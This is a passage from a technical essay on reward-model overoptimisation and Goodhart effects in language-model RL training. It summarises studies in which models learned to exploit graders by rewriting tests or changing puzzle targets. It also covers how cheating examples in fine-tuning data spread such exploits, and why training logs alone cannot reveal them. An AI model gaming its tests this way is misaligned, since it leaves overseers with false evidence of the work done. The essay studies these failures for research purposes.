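Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that one can, in principle, compute the whole curve before any training. The gain in any score, including one that training doesn't use, equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between that score and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. A developer would draw answers from the starting policy, score them with both the proxy and the trusted measure, and estimate the covariance from those scores. In their tests the estimates typically settled within a thousand samples per prompt, though more slowly when the KL penalty was weak. The forecast can be wrong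 if the sample misses rare answers. In the three-answer example, 500 samples would contain no exploit about 60% of the time, and the forecast would then show the goal rising towards 1 and staying there.

### From the formula to a training step

The exponential formula describes where penalised training would end up if it found the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real algorithms with that optimum on a summarisation task and a safety task, using models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-n came close to the optimum at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain in reward, even after an extensive search for good settings. So we need a version of the argument that starts from the training update.

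Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give one. They call their trusted score the expert reward, and it plays the part of the gold reward. One training step changes the weights by some small amount $\Delta\theta$. To first order, the expert reward changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \nabla J_{\text{exp}}^{\top}\,\Delta\theta$$

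where $\nabla J_{\text{exp}}$ is the direction in weight space that raises the expert reward fastest. In plain gradient training, $\Delta\theta$ points in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so the expert reward goes up if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. One can estimate $\nabla J_{\text{exp}}$ on any step by scoring the same answers with the expert and computing the gradient from those scores.

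This requires access to gradients, so Ye and Benton simplify further. They treat training as if it moved the probability of each answer independently, in proportion to its proxy advantage:

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x, y)$$

where x is the prompt and η is a small step size. Multiplying by the expert reward and adding up gives

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\big] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\big]$$

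The last step works because proxy advantages average to zero on each prompt, so subtracting the expert's average for that prompt doesn't change the result. The gain is roughly the average product of the two advantages, which is again the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

The correlation has to be calculated within each prompt, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. A grader might give high scores to every story about the sea and low scores to every story about tax. If the expert happens to share that taste, their raw scores will correlate across the whole dataset, but the grader may still be unable to tell which of two stories about the sea is better. Ye and Benton warn of this bias and mainly report the correlation between advantages, which they compute for each prompt and then average. They needed on the order of a thousand samples to measure it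 cleanly.

An average of correlations can also mislead, because a correlation doesn't reflect how much expert scores vary on each prompt. Suppose the correlation is +0.5 on a prompt where expert scores vary by 2 points and −0.2 on one where they vary by 10. The average correlation is +0.15. But if the proxy's scores have the same spread on both prompts, the first contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the second contributes −0.2 × 10 = −2, so a small push on the proxy should lower the average expert score.

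A similar result holds exactly for success conditioning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) covers the case where a proxy is used to pick the successes. At each decision, the true improvement equals the improvement from imitating real successes, multiplied by the correlation between the proxy and true advantages and by a positive factor. That factor depends on how strongly the model's choices affect success under the proxy, relative to how strongly they affect real success. Imitation therefore helps if the correlation is positive and harms if it is negative.

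### When the grader only passes or fails

With a pass/fail grader and answers that are simply right or wrong, the covariance takes an especially simple form. If the policy is right with probability p, it equals

$$p\,(1-p)\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that pass and FPR is the share of wrong answers that pass. A test suite could let through 60% of wrong programs and still push the model in the right direction, provided that it passed more than 60% of the correct ones.

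Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this sign rule for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and test it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python, and corrupted the grader's verdicts by varying amounts. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when TPR was larger than FPR and fell when it was smaller. Their theory also implies that when TPR is larger than FPR, noise slows learning but doesn't lower the accuracy the model eventually reaches.

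That second claim depends on the two rates staying constant. The experiment used synthetic errors. With a real test suite, certain wrong programs pass every time, and the FPR rises if the policy produces more of them as it trains. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift and that their equation gives the direction of learning only at a given moment.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines test suites whose weaknesses arose naturally. The share of wrong programs that passed drifted down in one of the three families it tested and stayed flat in the other two, whereas the theory predicts it should eventually disappear. The average share doesn't show which errors were rewarded or on which tasks. In one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

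### What Ye and Benton measured

Ye and Benton ran their tests on two tasks that no program can grade. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with 500 prompts for training and 150 for evaluation. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment, with about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. The expert, a stronger model, scored the outputs out of 100. It was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The proxy was the same model as the policy and used the expert's grading prompt.

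The proxy's scores correlated positively with the expert's before training, so by the local argument we should expect an early gain. In both settings, the expert reward rose and then fell within a few hundred steps, while the model was still training on the proxy. The turning point varied a lot, even between runs that differed only in their random seed.

The early gain from proxy training was larger for research plans than for stories. At the best checkpoint, the expert's scores had risen by about 7 points for research plans and 3 points for stories. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 18 and 39 points, so proxy training achieved 39% of that gain for research plans and 8% for stories. The expert's score for a single story varies by 4 to 5 points between gradings, so a 3-point gain is visible only in averages over many stories.

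The paper is mainly about refreshing the grader during training, and the researchers used the correlation to choose between grading prompts and to interpret their runs. The correlation fell during optimisation, and tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. One proxy learned only the expert's numerical scores, and its correlation dropped sharply along with the expert reward after a few hundred steps. The correlation fell much less for another proxy, which learned the expert's full written critiques.

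The starting correlation was a fair guide among similar proxies but a poorer one across different kinds. Among rubrics, which are written marking instructions for the grader, those with a higher starting correlation usually led to a better peak. Prompts with a few worked examples of grading could match the expert closely at the start, but the policy over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. Proxies that had learned from different stages of a run also had about the same correlation near the starting policy, and those from later stages showed a higher correlation only after several hundred steps. We would expect this from the identity, since the starting covariance fixes only the starting slope.

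Some results go against the simple argument. In the later rounds of one rubric run, the correlation was at times positive while the expert reward fell. The more detailed gradient estimate did no better. When Ye and Benton added up its predictions step by step, it overwhelmingly predicted improvement, even in stretches where the expert reward fell. Around step 560 of one run, it did predict a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred.

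Losses in these tasks seem to come more suddenly than gains. A story can become incoherent or far too long within a short stretch of training. In one run, the expert reward dropped sharply at step 700, when answers became far longer and began to switch languages. A first-order estimate assumes that each step changes things only slightly, so it would miss much of such a collapse.

I think the measurements are good evidence that the goal rises at first, but weak evidence for anything more precise. They cover two tasks, with one or two seeds per method, and use a language model in place of the human expert.

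### How real updates depart from the argument

Both versions of the argument that use answer probabilities assume that each answer's probability rises or falls according to its own advantage. But training a language model changes weights that all answers to all prompts share, so it cannot adjust each answer's probability independently.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out what this does in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. Each answer y has a fixed list of features $\phi(y)$, and the weights turn these into a logit, a number that sets the answer's probability relative to the others. During training the logit changes at the rate

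$$\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

The first term is the answer's own contribution, and the sum is the push from every other answer that shares features with it.

Even with no shared features, the first term differs from the idealised rule because it multiplies the advantage by the answer's probability. In the three-answer example, the idealised rule pushes the exploit 2.7 times as hard as the good answers. With separate logits and plain gradient training, the push on the exploit is about 150 times weaker than on the good answers, because the exploit is so rare. In a related result, Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy is wrong only on sufficiently improbable answers, training on it produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The maximum probability allowed for those answers falls exponentially with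 the length of training, so the guarantee is most useful for a small push.

The sum can raise a rare exploit that resembles a common good answer, and it can hold down a good answer that resembles a common bad one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed the second effect in maths problems in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. Using models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, they applied a single GRPO update for one question, measured how much the likelihood of the sampled correct answers changed, and reset the weights before the next question. For some questions, the correct answers became barely more likely, or less likely. The penalised answers to those questions were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so penalising every token in them also penalised steps that the correct answers needed.

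Errors in the proxy explain only part of this result. The reward wrongly penalised right answers in the wrong format, but the nearly right answers really were wrong, and penalising them also held back the likelihood of correct answers. When Deng and colleagues stopped penalising wrong answers, the likelihood of correct answers rose much more, but average performance on the maths benchmarks was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO.

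Prompts interfere with each other as well. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, when the developer also cares about pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. On any one prompt, whatever raises one raises the other. But pass@k training weights each prompt by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where p is the current success rate on that prompt, so it favours hard prompts.

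For example, a slight increase in one shared weight might add 2 points to the success rate on a medium prompt, which the model solves half the time, and take 1 point from a hard prompt, which it solves a tenth of the time. Training on pass@1 would raise the weight, since the gain is larger than the loss. Training on pass@8 would lower it, because pass@8 multiplies the change on the medium prompt by 0.06 and the change on the hard prompt by 3.8. The hard prompt would then gain 1 point and the medium prompt would lose 2, so average pass@1 would fall while average pass@8 rose. Checking each prompt separately would not reveal this conflict between the proxy and the goal, because pass@1 and pass@8 rise and fall together on any single prompt.

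The optimiser is a smaller complication. Ye and Benton trained the story writer with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so the update doesn't point exactly along the proxy's gradient. If the angle between the proxy's gradient and the goal's is only slightly less than 90 degrees, a small step may therefore not raise the goal.

The same sharing also makes training useful beyond the training set. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) points out that if updates on one example had no effect on any other, training could neither degrade performance elsewhere nor improve it on unseen problems. The covariance argument, taken literally, explains only why a model gets better at the prompts it trains on. Ye and Benton's early gains appeared on stories and research plans for prompts outside the training set, so they depended on the interactions between examples that the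 argument leaves out.

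## Why does training often reinforce the intended behaviour first?

In the three-answer example, the goal rose at first because only one answer in a thousand was an exploit, a figure we assumed. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes, so it tends to strengthen whatever already earns reward fairly often, which on many tasks is an honest attempt.

The easiest way to raise a metric is often the intended one, in the sense that the model is already more likely to try it, even if another way would take less work. Overwriting a test so that it always passes takes a line or two of code, far less than solving the problem, but most models seldom do it unless something in their earlier training taught them to.

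### Training amplifies what the model already writes

Suppose a training step samples eight answers to each of 32 prompts, 256 in all. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and exploits make up 0.1% of answers. On average, about 77 honest answers earn reward in each step, while more than three-quarters of steps contain no exploit at all. In those steps, an exploit's probability can change only because it shares weights with the answers that were sampled.

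When the model does find an exploit, how strongly training reinforces it depends on the other answers to the same prompt. Under GRPO, if four of the other seven answers are right, the exploit's advantage is about +0.8. If all seven fail, it is about +2.6. Training therefore reinforces the same exploit more than three times as strongly on a prompt the model can't solve honestly as on one it often solves.

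Direct evidence that GRPO favours common answers comes from comparing only correct answers. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranks the correct answers to each problem by their probability under the starting policy, and finds that GRPO usually made the common ones more probable but seldom did so for the rarest. *ReCo* (2026) traces this partly to repetition, since an answer sampled more often receives more total gradient. GRPO's token-level weighting adds to the effect by amplifying choices whose probability has already risen.

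*ReCo* corrects for the repetition by scaling each answer's update according to how often the answer should occur, and the trained models then find a wider range of correct solutions. The correction would presumably help rare exploits too, because it treats a rare exploit the same as a rare right answer with the same score.

### Best-of-n can multiply a probability by at most n

For best-of-n there is a strict limit on how fast a rare answer can spread. An answer can win only if it is among the n draws. Each draw produces answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, so the chance that at least one of them does is no more than n times that:

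$$\pi^{(n)}(y) \le n\,\pi_0(y)$$

The limit also follows from the exact formula. Beirami and colleagues show that, when no two answers have the same score, the probability of $y$ under best-of-n is $F^n - G^n$. Here $F$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $G$ is the chance that it scores lower. This factorises as

$$F^n - G^n = (F - G)\,(F^{n-1} + F^{n-2}G + \dots + G^{n-1})$$

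The bracket $F - G$ is just $\pi_0(y)$, and the other bracket is a sum of n terms, none larger than 1.

Most answers gain much less than the limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives a multiplier of $nF^{n-1}$ when scores vary continuously. The table shows this multiplier for answers at different points in the starting policy's ranking.

| Position in the proxy ranking | Multiplier, n = 4 | Multiplier, n = 64 |
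|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| 90th percentile | 2.9 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 3.9 | 34 |
| Top | 4 | 64 |

Light selection favours everything the proxy scores well, and most of that is honest if exploits are rare. In best-of-4 sampling, an honest answer at the 90th percentile of proxy scores becomes 2.9 times as likely, while an exploit at the very top becomes 4 times as likely. Only heavy selection strongly favours the top score over merely good ones. In best-of-64, the exploit becomes 64 times as likely and the honest answer a twelfth as likely. If exploits start at 0.1% of answers and outscore everything else, they make up 0.4% of the answers from best-of-4 and 6% of those from best-of-64, and they reach half at n = 693.

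The same limit applies to harm. If each answer's harm is scored as zero or more, the average harm under best-of-n is at most n times the starting policy's average, because no answer becomes more than n times as likely. This holds even if nobody knows which answers are harmful.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had based a design for AI agents, the quantilizer, on this idea. She presented it at a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top slice of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. If the slice is the top 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. Best-of-n has the same limit as a quantilizer that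 picks from the top 1/n.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep costs within such a limit. A commenter on the post *explained simply quantilizers* explains that you can't do better if all you know about the hidden cost is that its expected value is bounded under the base policy. The commenter describes taking the best of N samples as simpler and almost as good.

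A limit on the multiplier helps less when exploits are common in the base distribution. If the starting policy already exploits its grader 10% of the time, a tenfold limit would allow it to do so every time. The post *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust the base distribution when it comes from a human teacher, who may forget to penalise some failures but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. Something similar is plausible for language models, because developers read samples before training and are more likely to notice an exploit that appears in one answer out of ten than one in a thousand.

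Taylor's paper also shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit applies to each choice separately, so if each of ten successive choices can double in probability, the whole sequence can become 1,024 times as likely. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because each step samples from a policy that earlier steps have already changed. For rewards between 0 and 1, the exponential formula for $\pi_t$ limits the multiplier to $e^t$, which is about 2.7 at t = 1 and about 22,000 at t = 10.

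### A race between an exploit and honest work

Suppose exploits start at 0.1% of attempts and always score 1, while honest attempts score s on average. Under the exponential formula, the log-odds between two kinds of behaviour grow in proportion to the gap between their scores, so after t units of pressure

$$\log\frac{\text{exploit}}{\text{honest}} = \log\frac{0.001}{0.999} + (1 - s)\,t$$

The log-odds of the exploit relative to an honest attempt start at −6.9. If honest attempts score 0.3, the log-odds rise by 0.7 per unit, and the exploit becomes as likely as an honest attempt after about 9.9 units. If honest attempts score 0.9, this takes about 69 units.

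| Exploit's starting share | Honest score 0 | Honest score 0.3 | Honest score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 69 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.6 | 46 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 22 |

*Units of pressure until exploits are as common as honest attempts.*

Under this rule, the score that honest attempts receive affects the delay more than the exploit's rarity does. When honest attempts score 0.3, making the exploit ten times rarer delays it by only 3.3 units of time. Raising their score to 0.9 makes the exploit take seven times as long to overtake them.

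But competition between exploits and honest attempts doesn't itself make the model better at the task. If honest attempts keep scoring 0.3, exploits replace them and performance on the goal falls slowly from the start. Performance rises only if honest attempts improve while exploits are still rare. Suppose the honest score climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over the first ten units and then stays there. After 9.9 units, exploits still make up only about 5% of attempts, and they don't reach half until about 39 units. Learning the task therefore improves performance on the goal and also shrinks the exploit's reward advantage over honest attempts.

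The race treats honest work as one strategy that the model either adopts or drops, with some average chance of success. If the model could instead learn to produce the successful attempts directly, the exploit would never become more likely relative to them under the exponential formula, because both score 1.

The arithmetic also probably overstates how fast a rare exploit spreads, because plain gradient training reinforces rare answers far more weakly than the exponential formula assumes. With a separate logit for each strategy, an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to catch up, rather than the 3.3 extra units the formula gives. Shared weights also change the pace, so predicting when the exploit takes hold in a real run requires measurements as well as arithmetic.

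### An open loophole that most models left alone

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where honest work and exploits are easy to tell apart. In the number game Countdown, a player must combine some given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test. It returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something it can reach, or rewrite the test to accept anything.

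The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The gold reward, which the researchers call the true reward, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An exploit is any attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the gold one. This environment has both a loophole and an easy, exact way to measure the goal, while most have only one of the two.

The researchers used GRPO to train eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and told them in the prompt that only a passing test would earn a reward. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole, while the other six got better at the puzzles. This is good evidence that an imperfect reward can teach the intended skill even when the exploit takes only a few lines of code, at least over a run of a few hundred steps.

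One transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows how an exploit can start. The model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried three combinations of additions and subtractions, wrote that the target might be unreachable, and changed the target to 175, the result of its last attempt. The puzzle has an honest solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10, but the model turned to the exploit because it had failed to find one. By the end of training, about 60% of the model's attempts were exploits, all of which changed the target.

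### How a few bad examples changed the outcome

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not exploited the loophole and fine-tuned them on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the test. About 190 of the 15,599 solutions they kept (1.2%) were exploits.

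The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several had learned to within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at exploit rates of 80–90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

When the researchers removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exploits stayed near zero. By the end, the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any version they tried. So the examples of cheating, not fine-tuning in general, made this model exploit the loophole.

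So few examples could matter because training can reinforce an exploit only if the model samples it. If a model exploits the loophole once in 100,000 attempts, a step with 256 attempts will include an exploit about once in 390 steps, so a short run may never reward one. At a rate of 1.2%, each step would include about three. The fine-tuned models may have started below that rate, but they only needed to exploit the loophole often enough for training to reinforce it.

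The examples also determined which exploit the models learned. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, while the 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target.

The researchers built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20% were exploits, and trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on each set. In all three models, exploits appeared latest with the 5% set. In Llama-3.2-3B, the exploit rate reached about 80% with all three sets, so the share of exploits changed only the timing, as in the race. In the two Qwen models, the share also changed the final exploit rate, which was about 19% and 40% with the 5% set and between 45 and 52% with the larger shares. The race doesn't explain this, because any exploit that scores higher in it keeps gaining until it takes over.

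The researchers attribute the effect to the ratio of bad examples. But every set had 2,000 examples, so a higher ratio also meant more bad examples, and this experiment can't separate the two. In the earlier experiment, Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples. Here it reached about 80% after training on 100 exploits among 2,000. This suggests that the ratio matters more than the number, although the two fine-tuning runs also differed in length.

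### What happened to the goal at the onset

In the two models that discovered the exploit by themselves, exploits became common as the gold reward levelled off. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on the contaminated data, the gold reward dropped as the exploits began, because the models stopped producing correct solutions that they had been able to produce before.

A plateau in the gold reward fits well with the idea that honest solving and the exploit compete during training. While the model is still getting better at the puzzles, the exploit's reward advantage shrinks. Once honest progress stops, the advantage stays constant and the exploit keeps becoming more common. A drop in the gold reward is also compatible with this idea, because a model that solves 80% of puzzles still earns more by rewriting the test every time. But the timing alone doesn't show why the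 exploits began to spread, because the gold reward will level off or fall whenever they start to replace honest attempts.

The behaviour also spread to other tasks. The researchers tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and asked a language model to flag solutions that copied the visible tests or returned fixed values to pass them. From the original model to the end of training, the flagged share of solutions that passed those tests rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. So a model may start a new task with a high rate of exploits because of its earlier training on other tasks.

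### When right answers and exploits earn the same reward

A pass/fail grader gives exploits no advantage over right answers, since both score 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses which of the two becomes more common during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The analysis assumes that the grader never changes and accepts every right answer along with some wrong ones, and that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps.

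Their simplest case has one right answer, one exploit and one answer that the grader rejects, each with its own logit. Write $p_G$ and $p_H$ for the probabilities of the right answer and the exploit, and $p = p_G + p_H$ for the chance of passing. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1 - p)\,(p_H - p_G)$$

When the grader rewards the right answer and an exploit equally, training favours whichever the model produces more often at the start. If the model initially gives the right answer 30% of the time and uses the exploit 0.1% of the time, the exploit becomes less likely relative to the right answer from the first step.

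In a real model, answers share weights. For each group of answers, let $s$ be the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of the whole group fastest. The subscripts G, H and N stand for right answers, exploits and rejected answers, and $q$ is the share of passing answers that are exploits. Training moves the weights along the gradient of the pass rate, which is

$$g = p(1-p)\,\big[(s_G - s_N) + q\,(s_H - s_G)\big]$$

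The log-odds of exploits against right answers change at the rate $(s_H - s_G) \cdot g$. Substituting gives

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\big]$$

Hack bias is never negative. Each exploit that passes adds to the gradient and makes exploits more likely, so the bias is weak while exploits are rare and strong once they are common. Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over right answers. For example, a programmer's attention to the details of the visible tests might help them write a correct program, but even more attention might lead to code written only for those tests. A model could learn both by changing in the same direction. Leakage is negative when learning to give right answers also moves the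 model away from exploits.

Moya and colleagues tested this with a small artificial policy whose features they could set by hand. One feature averaged +1 for exploits and −1 for right answers. They controlled leakage by changing that feature's average among rejected answers. Every run started with two-thirds of answers passing.

| Initial share of exploits among passing answers | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Probability of a right answer |
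|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rose throughout |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | fell throughout |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rose throughout |

*Leakage, hack bias and their sum are the values at the start of training.*

Right answers can become more common while exploits become a larger share of what passes. Their probability is $p_G = p(1-q)$, which changes at the rate

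$$(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

In both runs that rose and then fell, the exploit share was already growing at the start, but the pass rate grew fast enough to make up for it. With positive leakage, the two effects nearly cancelled from the start, so the improvement was brief. A developer who measured the goal during the rise would have seen real progress, even though exploits were already becoming more common.

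The last three columns also show that the starting share of exploits doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Three of the runs began with 30% exploits and ended differently only because the rejected answers had different features. The artificial policy doesn't show what leakage is typical of a large language model, because the researchers chose its features to produce each case.

### When exploits come first

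The claim fails when exploits are common from the start. Moya and colleagues show this with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a task that required replacing the digits in a sequence according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so the model could exploit the grader by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers.

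Twenty rounds of GRPO then raised the pass rate on test prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were right. The average curve showed no early gain, though the researchers evaluated the model only at the start and after 5, 10 and 20 rounds, so they could have missed a very short one. The simplest version of the theory predicts no shift towards either right answers or exploits when the two are equally common. The shift towards exploits probably happened because all prompts share the same weights, and copying a hint works the same way on every prompt while applying the rules doesn't.

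Exploits can be common even without such a contrived start. Judges and reward models often score longer or more persuasive answers higher, and every language model already produces some of those.

The claim also fails when the task is too hard to solve honestly. If every honest attempt scores 0, a prompt produces no gradient until an exploit appears, and training then rewards only the exploit. In the race, an exploit that starts at 0.1% draws level after 6.9 units, and the goal has had no chance to rise. Graded scores don't necessarily help. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO can then reinforce a failed attempt, because one that fails less badly than the rest of its group gets a positive advantage.

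However, difficulty can't fully explain which models cheat. In Countdown-Code, two models discovered the exploit on their own. One was among the smallest, but the other had 7 billion parameters, and several smaller models improved without cheating. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that size, architecture and pretraining data all contribute, but they don't separate the effects.

A developer can't tell from the training log whether every passing answer is right or some are exploits. Moya and colleagues prove this for a fixed grader. If the grader gives the same verdicts in both cases, the samples, rewards and weight updates are also the same, so no monitor limited to this information can tell the two cases apart. A developer can distinguish them by using knowledge of the task or by checking whether some of the passing answers are right.

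The researchers used such checks to correct training on the digit task. They pushed the weights away from known exploits, after removing the part of that push that would have changed how fast the pass rate rose. The model got 97.2% of test prompts right when they checked every passing answer, and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter of passing answers. The labels in these checks were always correct, which is easy to arrange for replacing digits but much harder for most of the work developers want from a model.

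## Why do the gains shrink before anything goes wrong?

Progress can slow long before a model finds a way to exploit its reward. Even if the proxy reward matched the goal exactly, early optimisation would bring the largest gains, because very good answers are rarer than fairly good ones and a model that nearly always succeeds has few failures left to learn from. Errors in the proxy shrink the gains further but don't necessarily reverse them. Slowing progress is therefore weak evidence that a model has started to exploit its reward.

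### Better answers are harder to find

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer measures quality perfectly. The expected quality of best-of-n is then the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution.

| n | Expected best | Gain per extra draw since the row above | KL divergence (nats) | √(2 × KL) |
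|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.061 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.012 | 3.17 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.001 | 5.91 | 3.44 |

*KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, the usual formula for best-of-n.*

The gains shrink here even though the scorer makes no mistakes, because a new draw helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. The 65th draw has a 1 in 65 chance of doing that. The first three extra draws add 1.03 standard deviations to the expected maximum, and the next 60 add 1.31. For large n, the expected maximum grows like $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, so doubling it requires raising n to about the fourth power.

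### KL divergence grows faster than reward

Reward also flattens when researchers plot it against KL divergence, partly because of how KL divergence measures change. By the earlier covariance argument, doubling a small change to the policy doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence has no term proportional to the change because the total probability that some answers gain equals the total that others lose.

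Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed roughly this relation while training dialogue models. The reward model's score rose approximately linearly with √KL, and the lines for different models were roughly parallel. They took this as a sign that most of the training made only small changes to the policy, and guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward. They plotted the proxy reward, so the result doesn't show that the goal rose in the same way.

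The same run can look different when reward is plotted against training steps instead of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. If reward grows with the square root of KL divergence, each step in such a run adds about the same amount of reward, so a curve that flattens against KL divergence is roughly a straight line against steps.

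When rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the square-root relation is exact even for large changes. The exponential formula for $\pi_t$ shifts the average reward by $t\sigma^2$ without changing its spread, and the KL divergence is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Eliminating t gives

$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The last column of the table shows this value for σ = 1. It is the most any policy can gain at that KL divergence, and best-of-n achieves between 91% and 94% of it.

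### Independent noise shrinks every gain

Suppose now that each answer's proxy reward r is its value to the goal, g, plus an error unrelated to g, and that both follow normal distributions with mean 0. An answer can get a high score by being good or by having a lucky error. Among answers with a given proxy reward, the average value to the goal is

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\; r$$

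Researchers call this effect regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean. The student with the top mark in one exam usually does a little worse in the next, because that mark was partly luck.

If the goal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 3, the proxy reward has variance 4 and standard deviation 2. The goal then rises by a quarter of every gain in proxy reward.

| n | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in goal | Gain in goal with a perfect scorer |
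|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 4.69 | 1.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

Picking the best of 64 answers with this proxy improves the goal about as much as picking the best of five with a perfect scorer. The goal is still rising at n = 1,000, even though the gap between it and the proxy reward widens at every row.

If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the average goal never falls, however hard one optimises, because more selection always raises the proxy reward and the goal gets a fixed positive share of it. The covariance argument leads to the same conclusion for the exponential formula. Optimisation shifts the averages of both proxy and goal but leaves their covariance at Var(goal), so the goal keeps rising at its starting rate. In the three-answer example, by contrast, the covariance turned negative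 as exploits became common.

This depends on the noise being independent of the goal and having thin tails. If the noise is heavy-tailed, selecting for high reward can select almost entirely for noise. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so their reward models' errors must have been worse than independent normal noise.

### More comparisons raise the limit slowly

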